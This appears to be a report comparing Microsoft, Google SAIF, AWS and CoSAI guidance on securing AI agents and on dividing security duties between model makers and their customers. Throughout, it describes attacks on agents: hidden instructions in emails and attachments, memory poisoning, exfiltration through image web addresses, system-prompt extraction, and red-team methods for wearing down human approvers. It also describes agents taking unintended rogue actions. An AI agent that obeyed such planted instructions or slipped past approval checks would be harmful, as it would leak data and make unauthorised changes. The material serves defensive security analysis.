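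Microsoft's second reason was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has become the usual way to connect models to outside tools. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. The third reason was that companies had started using agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. The fourth was that Microsoft's red team had spent a year attacking agents in use.

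The update added seven failure modes:

| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, template or other outside component contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any malicious code. |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task quietly change what the agent is working towards. |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions, and the agent coordinating the work believes it. |
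| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent. |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a long session biases the agent's later steps, and no single step sets off an alarm. |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into these connections, for example by using one tool server to override another. |
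| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask a person. |

Some of these entries overlap. An attack that hides instructions in the description of a tool the broker's assistant downloads fits both the supply chain and MCP entries. The stranger's white text was indirect prompt injection, and it would also have been a visual attack if the assistant had read the email off a screen instead of as text. Separate entries can still help, because a tester who had only tried hidden text in emails might otherwise forget to try it in images.

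The last entry is hard to reconcile with the bug bar. In 2023 Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, as a type of vulnerability. By June 2026 the bug bar listed this as not a vulnerability. In the same month, the red team reported that many of its most damaging attacks had depended on first extracting details like these from the system, often just by asking. The two positions are compatible if the bug bar rates only the final harm, and a well-designed system shouldn't depend on keeping its instructions secret. But if a researcher outside Microsoft found only this first step, Microsoft might not count it as a vulnerability.

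### What the red team reported

The testers bypassed human approval by wearing people down with requests and by breaking a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without any human action after the agent was started.

Microsoft observed indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning "at high frequency", and the testers often combined them. A single successful injection was enough to affect later sessions, because the agent carried the instruction into them. Attacks that built up over a session were hard to detect because defenders needed to examine the whole session, and most of the systems gave them no way to do that.

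The new advice on human approval follows from these results. A request for approval should list each part of a combined action separately, and the software should base the request on the action the agent is about to take, not on the agent's description of it. The broker's employee would then see the outside address and the attached client list, whereas a manipulated assistant might have described the message as a routine reply. Microsoft also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo, and monitoring for unusual numbers of requests.

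Microsoft's post reports the results only in words. Testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency", which could mean that they succeeded on 9 out of 10 systems or in most of their attempts on a single system. The post doesn't give the number of tests or say whose systems they were. The frequencies also depend on what the testers chose to try, and they don't show how often criminals use the same methods. Microsoft says the year's work showed that some of its earlier predictions were wrong, but the post doesn't identify them and mentions only additions to the taxonomy.

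Researchers outside Microsoft have published counts of agent failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes MAST, an academic taxonomy based on more than 200 records of agents working in groups. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories and gives each category's share of the failures. The largest category, problems with how the task was specified, accounts for about 42%. Counting is easier there because the records don't come from confidential security tests. Still, Microsoft could publish how many systems it tested and how many it broke into without revealing how to attack any of them.

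Outsiders can verify some of this. Anyone can count the vulnerabilities in MCP software, which are listed in a public catalogue. Another laboratory could rebuild the memory-poisoning experiment from Bryan and colleagues' description of the model, toolkits and test design, although it would have to write its own test emails. Companies can also try similar attacks on their own agents with PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit from Microsoft. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assessed how well the toolkit supports tests for memory poisoning, tool misuse and other threats to agents.

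The broker could use tests like these to find out whether its own assistant is vulnerable, but not to confirm how often Microsoft's testers succeeded. Microsoft sells AI assistants, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the failures of human approval. That makes the general finding fairly believable, and the broker would be sensible not to rely on an approval button alone. The ranking of the weaknesses is harder to trust without the underlying numbers.

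## Model creators and model consumers in Google's Secure AI Framework

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) began in June 2023 as six general pieces of advice for a company's security staff. In October 2024 Google opened a SAIF website with a questionnaire and a map of the risks to AI systems. The map assigns each risk to the companies that make models, the companies that build products on them, or both. A year later Google released SAIF 2.0, which added a second map, for agents.

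### The six elements

In its 2023 announcement, Google called the pieces of advice "elements":

1. Extend existing security to AI systems. For example, companies already clean the text that users type into web forms, and could adapt this to make prompt injection harder.
2. Add AI to the company's threat detection, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of a model.
3. Use AI to automate defences, because attackers will probably use it too.
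4. Apply the same controls across all the company's platforms.
5. Keep testing the defences and use the results to improve them, for instance by training a model further on attacks.
6. Assess each AI system as part of the business process it serves.

Phil Venables, Google Cloud's security chief, said in Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023) that basic measures like these could manage many of AI's risks. Most of the framework's elements would suit any new technology. The announcement names only four threats specific to AI: model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and extraction of confidential training data.

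Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a short guide to applying the elements, recommends that companies first work out what they want AI to do, assemble a team that includes lawyers and data scientists as well as security staff, and teach the team the basics. They can then apply the elements in any order. The guide says that responsibility for security depends on who develops a model, deploys it, tunes it or buys it ready-made, but it spells out only the developer's duties. The insurance broker could follow all six elements and still not know whether it or the model's seller should deal with hidden instructions in an email.

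### The risk map

The map divides the making and use of a model into four groups of components, which Google's *SAIF risk map components* describes:

- **Data:** the original sources, the filtering and processing, and the finished training data.
- **Infrastructure:** the code, the training and testing, the storage of data and models, and *model serving*, which means running a finished model so that applications can use it.
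- **Model:** the model itself, and the filters on its inputs and outputs.
- **Application:** the product that uses the model, and any agents or plugins the product calls.

For each of 15 risks, Google's *SAIF Risk Map* marks the components where the risk is "introduced", "exposed" and "mitigated". A risk is introduced where a person, process or system can bring it in, exposed where somebody can notice it or run into it, and mitigated where a company can do something about it. This use of "exposed" differs from the usual security meaning, which is "unprotected".

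Suppose an attacker puts false information about flood insurance on a public website, and a model maker later collects the page as training data. This is data poisoning at the data sources. The model maker might notice the false information while filtering the data. Otherwise, it might go unnoticed until a year later, when the broker's assistant gives a client a wrong answer. Google places the remedies early, in cleaning the data and controlling who can change it, so the broker could be the first to discover the problem and have no way to fix it.

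### Who is told to act

Google's *Risks* defines model creators as "those who train or develop AI models for use by themselves or others". Model consumers are "those who use AI models to build AI-powered products and applications". A consumer in this sense is a business or a developer. The broker became a consumer when it connected a bought model to its email. Its employees are only users, to whom Google assigns no risks. A company can be both a creator and a consumer, as Google is when it builds a product on its own model.

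The third column below gives Google's label for each risk as of February 2026. The fourth is a recount from Google's *Controls*, which lists 24 controls and who can implement each one. The recount leaves out the eight controls for assurance and governance, such as red teaming and staff policies, because Google wants companies to apply those to all risks.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Google's label | Who can implement the controls |
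|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters the training data | Creators | Both, if the consumer stores the model |
| Unauthorised training data | A creator trains on data it has no right to use | Creators | Creators |
| Model source tampering | Someone alters the model's code or weights | Creators | Both, if the consumer stores the model |
| Excessive data handling | A company keeps or uses people's data beyond what its policies allow | Creators | Both |
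| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model itself | Both | Both, if the consumer stores the model |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the software that puts the model into use | Both | Both, if the consumer stores the model |
| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions hidden in its input | Both | Both |
| Model evasion | A slightly altered input makes the model answer wrongly | Both | Both |
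| Sensitive data disclosure | The model or agent reveals private data | Both | Both |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts that weren't in its training data | Both | Both |
| Denial of ML service | Someone's queries use up so many resources that others can't use the system | Consumers | Consumers |
| Model reverse engineering | Someone copies the model by querying it | Consumers | Consumers |
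| Insecure integrated component | A flaw in a plugin, library or application lets an attacker in | Consumers | Consumers |
| Insecure model output | An output reaches a user or another program unchecked | Consumers | Both |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something its user didn't intend | Consumers | Both |

Google assigns 4 risks to model creators alone, 6 to both creators and consumers, and 5 to consumers alone. In the recount, 1 risk falls to creators alone, 11 to both, and 3 to consumers alone.

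Part of the difference comes from an ambiguity in the labels. Google introduces them as showing who is responsible for the controls, but the heading above each one is "Who can mitigate", and a party can be able to help with a problem without being responsible for it. A consumer that stores a copy of a model can control access to it but can't clean the data somebody else used to train it, so it is reasonable to make creators mainly responsible for data poisoning.

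The labels don't all favour model creators such as Google. Of the five risks that change in the recount, three had left out consumers and two had left out creators. However, two of the three that left out consumers affect only consumers that store models, and Google notes that many use models remotely. The third is excessive data handling, where Google's label looks too lenient on consumers. A broker that kept clients' questions to its chatbot for longer than it had promised would be mishandling their data even if it had never trained a model.

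### A hostile email on the map

The stranger's email to the broker shows how several of these risks can occur in a single attack. The broker's mail plugin fetches the message and passes it, hidden instructions included, to the model. An input filter might catch the instructions. If the filter misses them and the model treats them as an order, prompt injection has occurred, even if nothing else happens.

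Google considers prompt injection inherent in AI models. The framework's risk map shows it exposed at the input filter and in the model. The remedies are filtering inputs and outputs, which the model consumer can do, and training and testing the model to resist attacks, which is mostly up to the model creator.

The model now produces a request to open the client list and another to send it to the stranger. An output filter could still block both. If the assistant sends the list, it has taken a *rogue action*. The broker introduced this risk by connecting the assistant to a tool that could send mail. To reduce the risk, Google recommends checking outputs, giving the agent as few permissions as possible and perhaps involving a person.

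Either risk can occur without the other. If the assistant could only summarise messages, the hidden text might produce a misleading summary but no action. An agent can also take a rogue action without an attacker. In Google's *Focus on Agents*, an agent emails the wrong "Mike" and shares private information by mistake.

An *insecure integrated component* is a flaw in the software around the model. The stranger's attack doesn't need such a flaw, since the mail plugin could be working correctly when it delivers a real message and then sends another from an account it is allowed to use. But if the plugin accepted commands from anyone, assuming they came from an authorised user, the attacker could exploit it without deceiving the model.

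Google's description of insecure components blurs the boundary with indirect prompt injection, because it also covers plugins that make such attacks possible by passing on outside content. Any plugin that fetches email does this. On that reading, almost every indirect prompt injection would also involve an insecure component. A more useful test is whether fixing the plugin, without removing any of its functions, would have stopped the attack.

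When the client list reaches the stranger, the broker has also suffered a sensitive data disclosure. The email therefore involves three of the 15 risks, or four if the plugin was flawed. Google tells both companies to address the injection and the disclosure, but tells only the broker to address the action through which the injection caused the disclosure.

### SAIF 2.0 and the principles for agents

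When Kotsovinos and Flynn announced SAIF 2.0, they also said Google was building new security features into its own agents and donating the data behind the risk map to CoSAI. The new agent map adds detail to the application part of the original map. It separates the component that takes in information, the "reasoning core" that makes plans, the memory and tools the agent uses, and the component that displays its answers.

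The last of these matters for the broker because the stranger might tell the assistant to put an image in its reply and include a client's details in the image's web address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it would send the details to the stranger. Even if the broker had removed the assistant's ability to send email, it could lose data this way unless the application checked the reply before displaying it.

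The agent map lists only two risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. Its three controls correspond to three principles that *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) had set out for developers of agent products five months earlier.

**Agents must have well-defined human controllers.** An agent should be able to identify its controllers and distinguish their instructions from everything else it reads. It should also ask for confirmation before any critical or irreversible action, such as deleting a lot of data.

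**Agents' powers must be limited.** An agent's permissions should match its current task. An agent helping with creative writing, for instance, shouldn't be able to delete files. Users should be able to see and withdraw an agent's permissions, and the agent shouldn't be able to give itself more.

**An agent's actions and planning must be observable.** The system should log what the agent read, which tools it used and what it produced, and if possible the steps of its reasoning. The logs need protection because they may contain private data.

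The first principle is difficult to meet because it requires an agent to rigorously separate a user's instructions from untrusted text, and Díaz and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that current language models don't do this. In the abstract of *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework "aspirational".

Google combines two kinds of defence. One is a *policy engine*, software outside the model that checks each action before it happens. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user about purchases between $100 and $500. It might also stop the agent from emailing outsiders after reading something from a suspicious source. Fixed rules are predictable, but they can't easily distinguish a user who wants a document summarised and sent from an attacker who wants to steal it. The other kind of defence therefore uses AI, which can take context into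 account. Developers train the model on examples of attacks and use smaller models to look for suspicious inputs and outputs, but a new attack may still fool these models.

Díaz and colleagues also differ from the SAIF website on human approval. They ask for confirmation of critical or irreversible actions, whereas the website's control requires approval for any action that changes a user's data or is taken on the user's behalf. Their version is probably safer in practice, because if the broker's staff had to approve every routine reply, they would soon approve replies without reading them.

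### The self-assessments

The questionnaire on the SAIF website has 13 questions. Adkins and Venables (2024) presented it in *SAIF Risk Assessment* as a way to turn a conceptual framework into a checklist. A company answers questions about its data, models and applications, then immediately gets a report on the risks relevant to it, the ones it has mitigated and the controls that might help with the rest. Google says it doesn't collect the answers.

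Some of the questions in Google's *Risk Self Assessment* are too broad to show much about a company's security. One asks whether the company does adversarial testing and training to make its models and applications more resistant to attack. A company that ran a single weak test could truthfully answer yes. The answer affects five risks, and it is the only answer that affects two of them, model evasion and insecure model output.

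The only question about rogue actions is whether the company builds or deploys agents that can act for users. A company that limits its agents' permissions or requires approval for their actions would therefore get the same result as one that does neither.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* covers this in seven questions, which ask whether an agent has its own identity with limited access, keeps records, allows human oversight, has safeguards built into its model, has limits on its tools, screens inputs and outputs, and has been tested against prompt injection. These questions are much closer to what the broker needs to know. The advice on testing is less helpful because it only repeats the question.

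Google Cloud has also published a paper that matches SAIF's controls to settings and services in its own cloud.

### Should rogue actions fall to consumers alone?

There is a good argument for making consumers responsible for rogue actions. The broker decides whether its assistant can open client files, send email or act without approval. The model's seller doesn't know which files are confidential or which addresses belong to clients. Any model might be manipulated, so the broker needs limits that work even when the model's output is wrong.

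This explains why Google included consumers but not why it left out creators. Google lists output filtering as a control against rogue actions and says creators can implement it. In the agent questionnaire, Google also describes a model with built-in safeguards as "a strong initial protection against rogue actions", and only the model's creator can train such a model, although the broker can choose it.

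Google already assigns prompt injection to both groups, and it could argue that these safeguards mostly protect against that. This would cover the stranger's email but not the message to the wrong Mike, which involved no injection. Google attributes accidental rogue actions to mistakes in planning, reasoning or perception, and says people sometimes call them "misalignment". The broker could tell its assistant to ask whenever two contacts have the same name, but it would need the creator to retrain a model that is generally too quick to guess.

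Adam Shostack, who also criticised Microsoft's taxonomy, raised a related problem in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Google's paper defines alignment as an agent's actions matching what the user intends. Shostack asked whose interests would count if the travel company Expedia used Google's Gemini model to buy him a ticket. If the agent favoured Expedia or Google over the passenger, limiting its permissions wouldn't help much, because buying tickets is its job. He found the paper useful overall but wanted it to be clearer about who has to do what.

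Model creators have some responsibility for rogue actions, because Google wants everyone to apply assurance controls to every risk. A creator that followed this advice would test its models for rogue actions. But Google also invites readers to use the map to find the risks that affect their type of organisation. A creator that did so would find rogue actions assigned to consumers, so "both" would be a better label.

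### Should copied models?

The case for making consumers alone responsible for preventing model reverse engineering is weaker. Google's remedy is to limit how many queries people can send through an application. This makes sense if the broker runs a public chatbot and someone uses it to copy its model. The seller would see many queries from the broker's account and might not be able to tell that they came from one visitor.

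But an attacker can also open an account with the seller and query the model. The researchers who copied the credit-risk model queried BigML directly. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* covers this case under model serving and calls rate limits and authentication "necessary" for models that people reach remotely. When the seller serves its own model, only the seller can set those limits.

The broker also has less reason than the seller to prevent copying, though it might limit queries to reduce its bill or keep its chatbot available. Google assigns the risk of outright model theft to both groups, and there is no obvious reason to treat copying differently.

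CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides the work among eight roles instead of two. In its example of a prompt injection that exposes personal data through a chatbot, the model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider must keep customers' systems separate, the application developer must limit what the chatbot can access, and the organisation that deploys it must have classified its data properly.

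CoSAI also has a role for companies that make frameworks for building agents, and gives them the main responsibility for safety controls around an agent's tools. Google's division has no separate role for these companies or for plugin makers. Under Google's division, the broker would have to deal with a flaw in its mail plugin, even though another company wrote the code. CoSAI's version is more precise, but a small broker would have to work out which roles its suppliers held before using it.

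### Companies that fine-tune a bought model

Suppose the broker buys a model and *fine-tunes* it (trains it further) on ten years of its own claims. The broker is now a creator, because Google's *SAIF Map* defines creators as those who "train or finetune" models. It is still a consumer too, because it uses the model in its own product, so all 15 risks apply to it.

This is sensible for some of them. The broker chose the claims, so it should check whether anyone has tampered with them and whether it is allowed to use them. If the finished model can repeat a client's medical history, it is because the broker put that history there. The broker may also have a copy of the model to protect.

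But the broker can't inspect or clean the seller's original training data. Google warns that a poorly protected base model is a risk to every model derived from it, because somebody may have trained it maliciously or tampered with it before the fine-tuning. The label "creators" covers both the company that made the base model and the one that adapted it, though Google's early guide had mentioned tuning as a separate case.

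CoSAI's eight roles don't fully settle the question either. Its model providers include companies that tune models, such as those that "significantly modify existing models for distribution". Its application developers may do only "light customization", such as writing instructions for the model or letting it look things up in documents. The broker has changed the model itself but doesn't plan to distribute it, so it fits neither description well.

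The simplest solution would be to divide the risks by stage, with the seller responsible for the original data and training and the broker for whatever it added. The broker would still need evidence about the base model, and Google recommends keeping records of where a model came from, what data went into it and how its makers trained it. If the seller won't provide these records, the broker can test the model but may not find a hidden backdoor, and it would have to decide whether to use the model anyway.

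## Shared responsibility in cloud providers' guidance

Google divides security work by a company's role, while cloud providers were already dividing it by the service a customer buys, under a principle called *shared responsibility*. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) traces the principle to early confusion about breaches, when companies began moving their systems onto rented computers. It was unclear whether the provider or the customer was liable if something went wrong, and the answer was that both were.

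### The division in ordinary cloud computing

In AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it puts there. The boundary depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual computer has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. If the customer only rents file storage, AWS runs the operating system and the customer decides who can open the files.

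Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* sorts cloud services into three types. With infrastructure as a service, the provider secures the data centre and the machines, and the customer secures everything it installs on them. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer writes the application. With software as a service, the provider runs the application too. In all three, the customer is responsible for its data, user accounts, devices and settings.

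In practice, shared responsibility mostly means that AWS and the customer have separate jobs. Both install security updates, for example, but AWS updates its own infrastructure and the customer updates its own software, so each can finish its part without the other.

### What changes when the service is a model

A language model can't restrict information it learned in training to certain users, the way a payroll database can show a manager only the salaries in her own department. AWS warned in 2023 that giving someone direct access to a model means giving them permission to access all the data in its training set.

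Users also have more influence over a model than over other software, because they can change what the model does with an ordinary sentence. Microsoft therefore puts more emphasis on educating users and updating acceptable-use policies. These measures help with careless employees, but not with an attacker who hides instructions in a document.

The model may come from a third company, separate from the customer and the cloud provider. AWS's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from Anthropic, Meta and others. AWS advises customers to check the model maker's legal terms as well as the cloud provider's.

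### The AWS matrix for generative AI

The Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix sorts a company's uses of AI into five *scopes* by how much of the model and its data the company owns.

| Scope | What the company uses | What AWS wants it to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumer app | A public chatbot, free or paid | Keep personal and confidential data out of it |
| 2. Enterprise app | Business software with AI features, under a contract | Get contractual protections, including a way to keep its data out of training |
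| 3. Pre-trained model | Its own application, built on another company's model | Control which data reaches the model |
| 4. Fine-tuned model | Another company's model, trained further on its own data | Treat the model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data in its training |
| 5. Self-trained model | A model it trains from scratch | Do the same, and write the terms for outside users |

AWS applies five security disciplines to each scope: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience. The work in each discipline changes with the scope. For risk management, a company in Scope 1 or 2 assesses its supplier, while a company in Scopes 3 to 5 builds a threat model of its own application. For resilience, both plan for supplier outages, but the company in Scopes 3 to 5 also has to design its application to handle slow or failed responses.

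The current version, AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, keeps the scopes and disciplines but changes the advice on fine-tuning. In 2023 AWS accepted that a company might train a model on personal data, and told it to classify the model accordingly. AWS now also recommends leaving such data out of training and having the application look it up when needed. Its new example for Scope 4, a model that summarises patient records, fits this advice only if the training texts teach medical terms and style without the patients' details.

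The matrix mostly describes the customer's work and includes little about what AWS does. In May 2026, CoSAI noted in a framework that an Amazon employee had reviewed that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI. To find out what AWS is responsible for, a customer has to combine its ordinary shared responsibility model for the cloud with the documentation for each service.

### The AWS matrix for agents

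The matrix for agents is based on a distinction between agency and autonomy. *Agency* is what a system can and may do, such as which records it can change. *Autonomy* is how freely it acts without a person's involvement. For example, an agent could have the power to change every record in a company but need approval for each change.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes, which correspond to the four versions of the calendar assistant:

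| Scope | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read and recommend | Start the task and make any changes themselves |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes after approval | Start the task and approve each change |
| 3. Supervised agency | Make changes within set limits | Start the task and step in if necessary |
| 4. Full agency | Start tasks itself and carry them out | Supervise and audit |

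For each scope, AWS lists controls in six areas: identity, memory and data, logging, safeguards on the agent and its model, limits on its actions, and the coordination of its tools. The controls get stricter as the scope rises. In the 2025 version, for example, a Scope 2 agent needs a record of what people approved, a Scope 3 agent needs a record of its reasoning as well as its actions, and a Scope 4 agent needs continuous monitoring of its behaviour.

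AWS recommends starting at Scope 1 or 2 and moving up as the company gains experience. Its later report *Reimagine 2026*, based on interviews with 154 executives, compares this gradual approach to a new employee's probation, according to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026). However, Scope 2 depends on people checking requests properly, and Microsoft's red team found human approval easy to bypass. AWS does recommend training approvers and making approvals expire.

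AWS defines agency and autonomy separately, but its scale raises them together, from none to limited, high and full. An agent that can change every record, but only with approval, doesn't fit well because its autonomy is limited and its agency isn't. An agent that can read every employee's medical notes but change nothing belongs in Scope 1, the lowest. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposed a multi-dimensional version. A single scale is easier to use, but a company that relies on it should also record which data each agent can reach.

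### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The *AI platform* is the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The *AI application* is the product built around the model, including its plugins and connections to data. *AI usage* is how people use the product and covers accounts, policies and training. Whoever performs a security task is generally responsible for it.

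The layers are parts of a system, whereas AWS's scopes are ways of obtaining one. They can be lined up approximately:

| AWS scope | Nearest Microsoft service type | Platform | Application | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Software as a service, such as Copilot | Provider | Provider, with settings for the customer | Mostly customer |
| 3 | Platform as a service | Provider | Customer | Customer |
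| 4 | Platform as a service | Provider, except for the customer's training data | Customer | Customer |
| 5 | Infrastructure as a service, with the customer's own model | Customer, except for the infrastructure | Customer | Customer |

Microsoft has no separate service type for the fourth scope, so that scope's row applies the rule that whoever performs a task is responsible for it. Microsoft's layers also don't distinguish an assistant that answers questions from one that changes records, a distinction covered by AWS's second matrix.

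Microsoft advises companies to "configure before customize", which means starting with a finished product such as its own Copilot and building something only if that isn't enough. Finished products leave the customer with the fewest duties, but CoSAI says their risks include limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data, and dependence on the provider's safety systems.

### A personnel assistant in four steps

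Suppose the broker wants an assistant to answer employees' questions about pay, leave and benefits. It first buys a finished application, then builds its own on a hosted model, then fine-tunes the model, and finally lets the assistant change personnel records. The AWS and Microsoft guidance would divide the work roughly as follows:

| Step | Classification | Providers' duties | Broker's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
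| Finished application | AWS Scope 2, agent Scope 1; software as a service | Run and secure the application and model; supply filters and settings | Agree the contract; manage accounts; choose which files the assistant can read; train staff |
| Built on a hosted model | AWS Scope 3, agent Scope 1; platform as a service | Secure the hosting; supply basic filters; train the model | Secure the application; check each user's permissions; defend against prompt injection |
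| Fine-tuned | AWS Scope 4, agent Scope 1; platform as a service | The same, for the original model and the hosting | Also check the training data and restrict who can use the new model |
| Allowed to change records | AWS Scope 4, agent Scope 2 or 3; platform as a service | The same, plus ways to identify the agent and limit its access | Also decide which changes it may make; set approvals; monitor and stop it |

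**The finished application.** The broker's most important decision is which files to connect. If it connects a folder of disciplinary letters that every employee can technically open, the assistant may quote one to anybody who asks. The broker, not the provider, would be responsible, because access settings belong to the customer. An employee who pastes the same letters into a public chatbot puts the broker in Scope 1, where it may have no contract protecting the data.

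With a hosted model, the broker now has to make sure that employees see only their own records. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) explains that AWS recommends having the database enforce this rule. The employee logs in, the assistant passes proof of her identity to the database, and the database returns only the records she is allowed to see. Telling the model not to reveal other people's records is less reliable, because a persuasive user might get it to ignore the instruction. Database enforcement is weaker for collections of documents, where the application does the filtering. For stricter separation, AWS recommends putting sensitive documents in a separate collection.

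If the broker fine-tunes the model on ten years of correspondence between staff and the personnel department, an employee who asks about sick leave might get details of a colleague's illness. The database's rules would not prevent this, because the information is in the model itself. The broker could let only personnel staff use the model, or remove the private details before training. Organisations in the AWS interviews redacted salary data and personnel decisions before processing. Redaction might not be enough at a small broker, where colleagues could recognise a case without the name.

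CoSAI makes the model's provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application's developer responsible for doing it. This seems wrong for fine-tuning on the broker's letters, which the provider didn't choose and may never have read. Microsoft's rule suits this case better because the broker selected the data and ran the training.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). This prevents the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone gets a program with more permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. For example, a junior employee couldn't use an AI assistant to raise her own salary if the payroll system would refuse the same request from her directly.

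She could still hide an instruction in a document attached to a leave request. When the personnel manager asks the assistant to process the request, it reads the instruction and raises her salary. The payroll system accepts the change because the assistant is working for the manager, who is allowed to change salaries. The attack stays within the manager's permissions, so it can succeed even if AWS's engineers are right that, with their method, "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries".

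Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that AWS specialists and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend sending high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is. That would help more here. The broker could also use one agent to read attachments and another, which never sees them, to change salaries. But this separation would fail if the first agent included the hidden instruction in its summary.

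CoSAI shifts accountability as an agent becomes more independent. At low levels of independence the user or organisation is accountable, then the application's developer, and at the highest levels the company that supplies the agent platform shares accountability. The broker built its own application, so the shift from user to developer would only move accountability from one of its departments to another. In AWS's matrix, the customer's monitoring work grows as the agent becomes more independent, with no corresponding shift of responsibility to the provider.

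### Duties that neither side can carry out alone

The hidden instruction in the leave request succeeds because the maker trained a model that sometimes obeys text in a document, and the broker gave that model access to salaries. The broker can't retrain the original model to resist such text, and the maker doesn't know which of the broker's records need protection.

AWS's *Prompt injection security* says that responsibility for preventing prompt injection in applications built on Bedrock "lies with the customer". AWS bases this on a comparison with SQL injection, where it provides a secure database and customers have to protect the applications they build on it. It expects the same of customers who build on a model.

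The comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection supports part of AWS's position, because a careless developer can make either attack much worse by giving the application too much access. But developers can't reliably prevent prompt injection, as they can SQL injection. AWS recommends removing special characters from users' input, which wouldn't stop an instruction in plain English. It also recommends its own filters and asking a model to judge whether an input is safe, but these may miss a new attack.

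Microsoft lists prompt injection among the risks customers need to address, but says an AI platform also needs a system that filters malicious inputs. CoSAI holds the model's provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, but is less clear about the documents an application retrieves. On a hosted platform, it marks responsibility for those documents as "shared", although its principle is that every activity should have exactly one accountable party.

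The maker could be responsible for how often the model obeys hidden instructions, and the customer for how much damage follows when it does. This is better than making the customer responsible for everything, but the two parts depend on each other, unlike two sets of software updates. The broker needs to know roughly how often the model fails before it can decide which changes require approval, and the maker can't produce a useful figure without testing the model on tasks like the broker's. Each would therefore have to give the other information, which a list of separate duties doesn't require.

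Even a setting that is clearly the customer's responsibility can depend on the provider. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* describes how AWS introduced data retention for some hosted models as an account-wide setting. The analyst accepted that configuration was the customer's job but objected that AWS had given no warning. If the broker's personnel assistant used one of those models, someone in marketing who changed the setting on the same account to try a new model could also affect the assistant. The personnel department might not know the setting existed, but it would still be responsible for it.

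### Customers who cannot inspect the model

The providers have a reasonable case for giving customers so much of the work, since the customer chooses the data and tools and knows which actions would be harmful. The case for making Google's model consumers responsible for rogue actions is largely the same. AWS also prefers fixed controls outside the agent to trusting the model. In the words of the guidance with SANS, "the model is never the control". If the outside controls are good enough, the customer doesn't need to inspect the model.

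This works for anything the controls can forbid outright. The assistant can't email salaries to a stranger if it has no way to send email. It works less well when the same action can be harmful or legitimate, as with the manager's salary changes. In those cases the broker depends partly on the judgement of a model it didn't train and can examine only by testing.

Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that model companies should have to provide proof that their controls work, as cloud services do. It proposes an equivalent of the SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that if one cloud provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls, customers still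 need ways to test whether the controls work.

Some of this evidence exists. AWS says it was the first major cloud provider to obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate concerns how AWS manages AI, so the broker couldn't use it to learn how often a particular model follows a hidden instruction. CoSAI's list of what customers should require from a model provider is closer to what the broker needs, because it includes red-team results and training data documentation.

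CoSAI sets no penalty for a provider that refuses; it leaves consequences to laws and contracts. A large bank might get the test results written into its contract, but a small broker will probably have to accept the standard terms. The broker can still test the assistant with its own hidden instructions and require a second person to approve every salary change. These changes are rare enough that the person might actually read the requests.

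## From general controls to named products

A framework's advice to the insurance broker might be to stop hostile instructions from reaching its model, which the broker could do in many ways. A vendor can narrow that advice to a specific product. For example, Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes a general control to block or restrict adversarial inputs. Writing for Google in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Curry and Chuvakin (2026) recommend "a dedicated AI firewall", which inspects all of a model's inputs and outputs, and suggest Google's Model Armor.

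Choosing a firewall narrows the broker's options more than choosing Model Armor does. A broker that has settled on a firewall can still compare rival products, but it may stop considering other remedies, such as preventing the assistant from emailing strangers.

### Google's two columns

*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, by Curry and Beanish, goes through all 24 SAIF controls in this way. The paper is for companies that use Google's models through Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for building and running AI, or that train their own models there. For each control, a column headed "What we do" lists the protections Google has built in, and another headed "What you should consider" lists optional services, tools and settings for the customer.

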